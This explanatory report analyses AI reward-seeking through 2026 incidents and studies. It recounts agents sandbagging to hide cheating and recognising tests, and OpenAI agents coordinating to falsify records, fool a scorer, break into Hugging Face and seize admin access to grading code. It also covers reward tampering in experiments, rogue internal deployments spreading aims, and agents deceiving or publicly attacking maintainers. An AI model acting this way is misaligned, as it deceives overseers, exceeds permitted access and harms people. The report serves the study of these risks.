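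The closest thing to a spontaneous case comes from Claude Mythos Preview, though *Reward Hacking* describes it only as possible sandbagging. The model had a near-perfect submission that it had obviously obtained by cheating. It submitted a less suspicious one instead and wrote that it was doing so to avoid detection. The model deliberately gave up part of its score, but it did so to hide cheating rather than an ability, and any reward-seeker that expected a penalty for cheating would have done the same. Arguments and staged tests therefore support the possibility of sandbagging to stay in use, but no case has been confirmed in operation.

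### Recognising a test

A model that can recognise a test may behave well only while it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this ability in the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier using only that activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. This means that, given one random prompt of each kind, the classifier rates the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes test prompts from real ones, but the result doesn't establish that they use it.

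*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard way to measure how reliably the strongest models recognise tests and how easily they can spot each particular test. The second measurement is useful to developers because they can learn little about how models behave elsewhere from a test that every model recognises.

Newer models also say more often that they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with different models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. In Apollo Research's scenarios, Astra voiced such awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios was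 not substantial evidence about its character in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Counts of a model's comments about testing can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent and differently worded refusals, rather than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

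Results conflict on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. In the blackmail test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved somewhat worse once researchers had suppressed its internal sense of being tested. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that a model's statements about being tested are a poor measure of its unspoken suspicion.

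*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay, gives awareness of the test as one reason to doubt Astra's clean record on the planted flags. The essay says that faked good conduct can't be ruled out, and that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests even without faking it. OpenAI calls part of this problem *oversight gaming*, in which a model reasons about how its developer will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI found a good deal of reasoning about grading in the planted-flag test. It says Astra's reasoning was largely about whether the exercise was intentionally impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about the planted flag itself.

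OpenAI also checked the replayed coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task where either model had voiced suspicion. So voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's improvement. The check can't rule out unvoiced suspicion, and Astra puts less into words than earlier models did.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested, because it may reason that nothing is at stake in a fake environment. The AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. After incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

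### The Hugging Face incident

The largest observed case of interference with a test took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

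OpenAI had some warning before the attack. Agents were already leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages when, on 26 June, they gained administrator access to it. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had given the agents access, and replaced the store, which erased the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart and began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym exercises, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended each agent to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

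Many of the exercises had no honest solution. ExploitGym estimates that in about 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to reach the flag. On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that this was true of its own exercise. It had noticed traces of other agents in the software store, and it left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

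The agents found a way to work out the correct flag for any exercise within hours, and could have submitted it for full marks. But under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used anything other than the specified flaw. After reading the academic paper on ExploitGym, the agents concluded that the scorer would check for this by reading a record of their work. OpenAI had not set up this check. Agents that had already seen the correct flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to notice and disqualify them.

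Much of the agents' later work was an attempt to deceive a scorer that did not exist. They tried to replace the software in their exercises with a version they could break honestly, to falsify the record of what they had done, and to interfere with the grading. A second agent, which had the same exercise as the founder and a much larger budget, acted as coordinator. In its active periods it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had worked on something that traced back to it. By 13 July, none of the three projects had produced a general method of passing. The agents did falsify entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, but every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial.

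The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents targeted the company's servers because they might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the group got into the servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, and around 700 took part in total. They reached several private database records and private collections of code. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

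### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
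| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software in their exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely and think the two reasons often overlapped. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something useful.

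Some agents did things that could only hurt their own chances. Learning about the scorer or the exercises sometimes required an experiment that might crash the agent running it or permanently ruin its exercise. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One recruiter told a hesitating agent that it was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the information would save hundreds. That agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but then concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". Another agent got approval for an experiment only on condition that it accept "permadeath". Several agents' runs ended during such experiments. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own version just before submitting it, because it put the risk to its exercise above 10% and the benefit below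 5%.

The agents often had ethical doubts but seldom acted on them. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent looked at what another had uploaded to Hugging Face, judged it malicious and decided not to take part. A second kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart the company's machines.

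The agents also rejected a plan to approach a person. One agent had come across access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for permission to use it. It was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access, and the first agent complied. The agent that cast the veto apparently objected to misleading a member of the public but not to breaking into a company's computers.

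The agents rarely tried to deceive people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying their records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they meant to fool the automatic scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were the bland descriptions that agents attached to harmful code they submitted to Hugging Face. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, although anyone with the full record could read it. No agent tried to warn a person, though between three and six considered it. Some of these decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

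### How much the investigation could establish

OpenAI allowed the investigators to address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and what happened after 13 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators said that, apart from cases they marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

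Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. Many of the records were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to say plainly that an agent had submitted malicious code under a false description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying by Sol, but weren't confident that they would have detected it.

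Critics objected to nearly all of these terms. Some said an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation sets its scope, edits its findings and decides whether to invite the same people back. Others thought it absurd to rely on a participant's account of what the participants had done. Some also complained that the agents had been leaving each other messages before the main period began, so the records might not show how the cooperation started. They said the investigators should have withdrawn if they could not see the earlier material.

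The investigators answered some of this in advance and some afterwards. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. They acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They could not have read so much material in the time without AI. They also pointed out that the causes of the behaviour had been outside their agreed scope from the start.

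OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they asked. They began with about 80 selected records and ended with about 1,300, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The extra records changed the findings, since the investigators discovered the falsified entries only on their third visit. The wider access supports OpenAI's claim that it cooperated, but the late discovery also gives some support to the critics, because a fourth visit might have turned up something else.

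The limits have less effect on the number of messages and the spread of the attack, which come from records that outsiders could count and cross-check. The finding that agents seldom set out to deceive people is one of the least certain, because it depends on Sol's reading of their motives, and Sol tended to judge those motives too charitably.

### Reward-seeking or a badly built test

ExploitGym's design was partly responsible for the incident. Agents were told to hack and warned that they would fail if they used another method, and many of them were given exercises with no solution. An agent with an impossible task has the strongest incentive to cheat, as the earlier inequality showed. The agents could also reach each other and the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that, according to later testing, the safeguards on its public products at the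 time would have prevented the incident. That may well be right, but safeguards that block an attack don't address the agents' incentive to attempt one.

Faulty tests can't fully explain this behaviour, because models respond to the same faults differently. On hard ExploitGym exercises, Sol attacked the planted flags in most attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI also built a simulated message board with instructions for agents to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. Astra may have held back partly because it recognised the tests, but an impossible exercise evidently doesn't force an agent to attack.

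The agents' mistake about the scorer is the best evidence of reward-seeking. Agents that could already work out the correct flag spent days looking for ways to make it acceptable to a reader who wasn't there. The real scoring would have accepted the flag at once, so these efforts followed from what the agents believed about their grader, which is what reward-seeking means here. A fixed habit, such as skipping tests, is an unlikely explanation because it would not have led agents to read a paper, infer a rule from it and organise several projects around that rule.

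Still, the agents do not match Mallen's reward-on-the-episode seeker, whose copies should readily report each other. These agents shared what they found, risked their own exercises for strangers and reported nobody to a human. Some of them may have had little to lose, since an agent that thinks it has already failed gives up nothing by volunteering. One wrote that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero". But some volunteers had large budgets left. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The behavior best fits an interest in high scores that extended to other agents' scores, combined with a learned readiness to help anything that looked like a team.

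Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to stay in use. They did not give that as a reason, and a system with that aim would likely have avoided a conspicuous attack on a well-known company. OpenAI responded by deactivating HPIM.

One of the investigators has since written, as a personal view, that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. The number of agents, the length of their projects and the falsified records are all reasons for concern. The comparison is harder to accept as a measure of motive, because these agents were trying to get a passing mark on an exercise. The case counts as interference with scoring observed in operation. The claim that the agents were seeking reward is based on their written reasoning and on inference from their actions.

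Researchers could test that claim more directly by giving HPIM the same impossible exercises and varying only what it believes about the scorer, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If copies that expected nobody to read their records simply submitted the flag, while copies that expected a reader began falsifying their records, the belief would be the cause of the falsification. The investigators had no access to HPIM, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

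## Access to the computers that train, run and score a system

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to satisfy a scorer they could not see. An agent that controlled the scoring computer could have read the scoring rules or entered a passing score itself. This is the most direct route to reward, because the agent does not have to persuade any reviewer, customer or official.

### The machines behind a score

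The coding agent's developer needs computers to train the agent, to run it for customers, and to store its tests and results.

The training machines give the agent its exercises, collect its rewards and adjust its weights. If the agent raised the reward for its payroll repair before its weights were adjusted, training would reinforce whatever it had just done, including raising the reward, so one success would make another attempt more likely. The agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds, which walks onto tiles to flip its own reward settings, is a simple example of this.

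The machines that serve customers hold a finished copy of the weights and use it to answer the hospital's requests. They assign no reward, so an agent that seeks only a high score has little reason to interfere with them. A deployment influence-seeker would have a strong reason to, because these machines determine which model does the hospital's work and what instructions it receives.

The developer also stores test exercises, settings, grading code and past results, and uses the results when deciding whether to release the agent. Changing the settings, code or results to get a better score is reward tampering. Reading the grading code doesn't change how the score is calculated, so it isn't reward tampering, but it reveals exactly which checks the agent must pass.

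A change on one of these machines can take effect at once, so even an agent that cares only about its current repair could gain from it. But computers keep logs, and a developer who reads them can restore the settings and retrain the agent. Developers also try to keep agents away from these machines by running the agents' actions in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. However, a sandbox often needs some connection to the rest of the company, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

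### A staged test from 2024

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early test of whether a language model would tamper with its own reward. The researchers trained a model in a series of settings that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. In the earliest, the model could score well by echoing users' political views, a form of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. In the final setting, the researchers let the model access a version of its own code and edit the part that set its reward. They never trained it in this setting, so its behavior there had to carry over from the earlier ones.

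The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to alter its reward in 100,000 trials. Chance can't explain the difference, because at the first model's rate the comparison model would have tampered about 137 times. The 95% upper bound on the comparison model's true rate is about 3 in 100,000, roughly 45 times lower than the first model's rate.

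Models that had learned sycophancy also falsified the checklist without being trained to, and models that had learned to falsify the checklist went on to change their reward. Training the sycophancy away made this tampering much rarer but did not stop it. Ordinary harmlessness training made no significant difference.

The researchers had made tampering easy to think of by rewarding dishonesty on purpose, telling the model that it was in training, and giving it a private space to plan. Anthropic made no claim about how models then in everyday use would behave. The experiment is good evidence that small forms of cheating can grow into reward tampering, but the rate it found applies only to this setup. Even so, a rate of 0.14% would matter in a long training run. The chance of at least one case in 1,000 opportunities is about 75%, and in real training the altered reward would then strengthen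 the behaviour.

### What later models have done

In 2026, Anthropic tried something similar with a much more capable model, training a version of Claude Opus on 80 sets of exercises that the company knew were open to reward hacking. The resulting model would do anything from flattering a grader to tampering with its reward. When the researchers made a task impossible, the model's rate of hacking rose from 37% to 97%. In a simulation, it also carried out nearly all the steps of the Hugging Face attack.

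However, the model behaved normally when there was no sign of a grader, and Anthropic's automated audit missed the problem. The model seemed to seek reward only for its current episode, like Mallen's reward-on-the-episode seeker. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation would probably conclude that it was safe.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a related, unintended habit in a real training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during the run. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing system, obtained the original package and copied it into its answer, which received a high reward. The agent had considered whether this raised "a grading integrity issue" before going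 ahead. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods later. This is stronger evidence about ordinary training than either of Anthropic's experiments, because OpenAI was trying to teach the model to do the exercises.

Other companies have had similar problems. In a May 2026 report based partly on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these included escapes from sandboxes, faked results and attempts to cover up what the agents had done. Without a count of the tasks on which agents behaved properly, the total can't be converted into a rate. It also combines agents that were seeking a score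 with agents that were merely careless about limits.

### The intrusion of 19 July 2026

The clearest observed case of this route followed the Hugging Face attack. From 13 to 19 July, agents again tried to get deeper into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a *cluster* (a group of linked computers) that supported the virtual machines OpenAI used in its research.

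OpenAI's summary in August mentioned the administrator access but not what the agents did to the tests. According to a fuller OpenAI account, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

A technical report from OpenAI describes probably the same episode. The agents in one evaluation run that day were copies of a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. These agents used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. They also obtained credentials for a service that stored OpenAI's secrets, and their changes may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found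 no effect on customers' data.

The agents interfered with the process that produces scores when they changed the evaluation settings, and by retrieving the grading code they could have learned how to satisfy it. Their motive is less certain. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover these events, and OpenAI's August summary quotes the agents' reasoning about Hugging Face but none from 19 July. An agent given a hacking exercise might also seek administrator access out of habit, since it gives access to everything else.

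That explanation fits the grading code less well, because an agent with no interest in its score would have little use for the code. An interest in the score would also fit what agents on the same exercises had sought from Hugging Face. On 9 July, one of them had planted its own version of a test program in OpenAI's software store, apparently to complete its exercise, though OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it. Reward-seeking is therefore the most likely motive for the events of 19 July, though the evidence is weaker than for the Hugging Face attack. METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models in such cases and search their training data, which would help settle the question.

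A security alert exposed the intrusion the same day. OpenAI stopped the exercises, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the cluster.

Detection had not always led to action, however. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff had traced the activity to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The staff reading the logs did not grasp how serious this was, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

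### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One fictional target had the same name as a real one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

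Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. The models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and did not make the checks that would have settled whether they were. Anthropic called the models reckless but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

These break-ins look much like those at OpenAI, but the agents had different aims. The Claude models were attacking systems they believed were the targets of their exercise. The agents on 19 July changed settings and took grading code that were part of the test's own infrastructure. A developer could have prevented much of the harm in Anthropic's cases by disconnecting the internet and giving accurate instructions, but neither measure would remove an agent's reason to look for its scorer.

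A model scores well on a hacking exercise by completing it, so a wish for a high score could still have made the Claude models too ready to believe that nothing was real. The judgment that they were reckless also comes from the company that trained them. But recklessness explains the known facts, and nothing public about the four cases suggests that the models tried to influence how they were graded.

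Counting break-ins will therefore not show how common reward-seeking is. In a hacking test that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. OpenAI reports that two events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Each event could reflect an interest in the score, a misunderstanding of the rules or carelessness.

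### Copies that run without the company's knowledge

An agent with enough access might use a company's computers to run more copies of itself. If the company does not know about the copies, and so does not monitor them, they are called a *rogue internal deployment*. In the May Redwood Research essay, Mallen argues that such a deployment could turn a modest aim into an ambitious one.

The coding agent might start a hidden copy of itself only to look for clues about its grader. The copy could then think for a long time with nobody reading its reasoning. Long reasoning leads current models to some strange conclusions, and Mallen expects the conclusions of more capable models to remain hard to predict and to lean in a dangerous direction. The copy has already broken the developer's rules, so an obvious next step is to keep the developer from finding out. A copy that began by wanting a good score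 for one repair could end up planning how to keep people from correcting it.

The new aim might then spread to other copies. While a copy that wants reward for its own repair gains little from persuading others to want the same, one with a large, long-term aim gains helpers whenever another copy adopts that aim. It could try to pass the aim on through the notes, memory files or shared code that other copies read. The aim would need to arise only once, perhaps by chance or during an unusually ambitious task, so tests before release could easily miss it.

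A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of spread. Let R be the average number of other copies to which each affected copy passes the aim before someone intervenes. If R is below 1, the expected total from one starting copy is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

That is two copies when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the aim can keep spreading until something stops it. Nobody has measured R for the aims of AI systems, and it would differ greatly between aims.

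Some parts of the argument have precedents. Mallen points to a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which he regards as a stray trait that spread during use. OpenAI found that in July its agents adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but took it as permission when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they were not a rogue internal deployment. Their aims became broader but, as far as anyone has reported, still concerned the exercises.

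No experiment or incident has shown a hidden deployment turning a modest aim into an ambitious one, so the argument as a whole is supported only by reasoning. Mallen thinks this kind of spread is the most plausible way for a model used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophe, but only "among implausible options".

There are good reasons to doubt that misalignment will spread during deployment soon. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls it "still quite unlikely right now", because current systems are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic similarly thought Claude Mythos Preview would usually lack the care and strategic skill to evade internal monitoring. Companies might add that their earlier models never tried to spread an aim this way. If an ambitious aim arose at random, the first attempts to spread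 it would probably come at moments when people would notice.

Redwood Research accepts most of this for current models but doubts that it will hold for long. Models already show signs that they could start hidden deployments and keep them running. A good record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones, because the skills the weaker models lack are the ones that are improving. The attempts also might not be random, because a copy with an ambitious aim could do nothing if it had no good opportunity.

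The strongest objection to the first step is that an agent seeking a score for one payroll repair has little use for a hidden copy that may take days to produce anything. Anthropic's reward-hacking version of Opus showed no sign of seeking reward beyond its current episode. A reckless agent might still start a hidden deployment for a trivial reason, but the later steps depend on the agent developing longer-term aims, a change nobody has yet observed.

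Redwood Research's review of company risk assessments found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos addressed aims that spread during use, and that report's overall assessment of risk did not reflect the discussion. Companies usually test a model's motives before release and assume they will stay the same. If Mallen is right, a company would have to keep checking those motives for as long as the model is in use.

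## Recruiting outsiders by trade, persuasion or threat

Some people who can affect an AI system's score have no connection with the company that built it. Suppose the leap-day fault in the payroll program comes from a free software library that a volunteer maintains. The coding agent writes a correction, but the payroll repair will pass its checks only if the volunteer accepts it. The agent could offer to fix ten other faults in return, explain why the correction is right, or threaten to publish something unpleasant about the volunteer.

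These approaches differ in why people help the system. In *trade*, they expect a benefit from it. In *persuasion*, they act on something they have come to believe, true or false. Under a *threat*, they fear harm the system would otherwise do to them. People must also believe an offer or a threat before they act on it, but that belief is about how the system will respond to their answer. In persuasion, the belief is about something else, such as whether the correction works.

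A true warning can look like a threat. Suppose the agent correctly tells the volunteer that thousands of payrolls will fail on the next 29 February unless somebody fixes the library. This is persuasion, because the fault already exists and the agent won't do anything to the volunteer for refusing. But the agent's score depends on the volunteer's answer, which is a reason to ask what the agent left out, such as a simpler fix that someone else has already submitted.

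Suppose the agent has found a second fault and will describe it only if the volunteer accepts the first correction. One way to tell a trade from a threat is to ask whether refusing would leave the volunteer worse off than if the agent had never made contact. Here it would not, because the volunteer would not have known about the second fault anyway, so the offer is a trade, though a hard bargain. If the agent would respond to a refusal by attacking the volunteer's reputation, the volunteer would be worse off, so the agent has made a threat.

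The agent could also say openly that it is an AI system, that its score depends on this correction, and that it would like help. A volunteer who agrees out of kindness acts on a true belief about what the agent needs, so the request is the mildest kind of persuasion. The library's users may still suffer if the volunteer would have rejected the same code from anyone else.

### Getting help through the internet

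Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book, that a system isn't really trapped on its owner's computers if it can talk to users or reach the internet. It could get help from outsiders by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

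These examples show that text from a language model can get people to go somewhere. But the people in the parade example were hoping to see a parade, which is very different from doing a risky favour for a machine. The comparison with crime bosses is also imperfect, because a boss in prison has associates who knew him before his arrest, money they can spend for him, and a record of punishing people who cross him, while an AI system writing to a stranger for the first time has none of these.

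The most obvious obstacle is money, because an AI system can't legally own anything and any budget it spends belongs to a person or company that can check the accounts. Paying outsiders therefore looks like the least practical of the four methods at present. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only one of the methods to work, and an AI system can ask people for help without paying them.

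Lacking a real identity does not necessarily stop an agent from approaching outsiders. In the hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late July 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created fake online identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Nobody had told it to do any of this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face that same month had rejected a much milder plan to write to a dataset's owner, so an agent's willingness to break into computers is a poor predictor of how it will treat people.

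The fake identities didn't earn enough trust from the maintainer, who rejected the code. A person who can inspect what a system requests doesn't have to rely on who seems to be asking. That protects a software maintainer better than it would protect someone asked for a favour with no visible purpose.

Detection is the hardest obstacle, because anyone the system approaches could report it. Suppose one stranger in 50 would help and one in 20 would report the approach. A system that writes to 50 people can expect one helper, but has a 92% chance of being reported at least once. AISI's staff discovered the incident in another way, when their general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

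According to figures quoted by Cyber Daily, the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted in this test came from only 10 of 122 runs, and most involved Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately allowed open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so these figures don't indicate how often agents take such actions in ordinary use. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that AISI regards the deception as a by-product of agents pursuing their task. An agent that wanted a high score on the exercise could have acted the same way. The test therefore produced a real attempt to recruit an outsider by deception, but the motive remains open.

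### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Another case happened outside a safety test. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every new contribution. The maintainers had also set this task aside for new programmers to practice on.

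The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and searched the internet for personal information about him. It guessed that he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". It later posted an apology and kept sending code to other projects.

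The article fits none of the three forms neatly. The agent punished Shambaugh for a decision he had already made, without first threatening him. But he could still have reversed the decision, and he read the article as an attempt to shame him into doing so. Punishing one maintainer also gives others a reason to fear refusing. The agent tried to persuade readers too, asking whether "gatekeepers" like Shambaugh should decide who may contribute.

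Shambaugh didn't give in. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, whoever had written the code. The agent did better with the public. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online took its side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its article without reading his account or the full discussion. This is his own informal count, but he had little reason to exaggerate his opponent's support. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error.

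404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar, later case in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

### What the agent's instructions explain

The person who ran MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an AI agent working on a computer with little oversight. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. Most of the operator's later messages were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator only told it to act more professionally.

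The simplest explanation is a file describing the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, push back against intimidation and not stand down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh is struck mainly by how tame the file is, since nobody had needed an elaborate trick to get past the model's safety training. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had first appeared, so the agent may have added it itself.

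Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The activity record supports the first possibility. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours in. The posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand. But an operator could have sent an instruction at any point in that time. The only denial comes from an anonymous person with an interest in making it, and there is no public log of what the operator typed. Shambaugh's odds seem reasonable, including the combined 25% chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack.

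Nothing in these accounts suggests that reward played a part. No one has reported that anybody was scoring the agent's work, and its personality file is enough to explain a combative reply to a refusal. Training might still have contributed, since a model rewarded for working code in thousands of exercises could have picked up a general drive to get its code accepted. That would be hard to check, because it isn't clear which model wrote the article. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator rotated between several.

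There is slightly more evidence that the agent wanted to stay in use. The mission stated in its profile was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". But this was a character introducing itself on a website, and Shambaugh reports no attempt by the agent to keep itself running.

Shambaugh compares the attack with the staged tests in which Anthropic's models blackmailed an executive, and The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* repeats the comparison. Unlike those models, MJ Rathbun did not face replacement and had no damaging secret to use. The case is better evidence that an agent with combative instructions and a blog will use the blog to attack people than that AI systems will fight to survive.

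### Trade without enforceable promises

In a trade, an AI system can mainly offer its work, such as code, research or advice. Exchange is easy when both sides deliver at once, as when a maintainer reads a correction and accepts it on the spot, but difficult when one side has to wait. A volunteer who accepts a correction today in return for ten more next month is relying on an agent whose developer may have retrained or replaced it by then. The volunteer can't sue the agent, which has no property to lose. People can also edit and copy such agents without limit, as Shambaugh points out, so it may be unclear which one made the promise.

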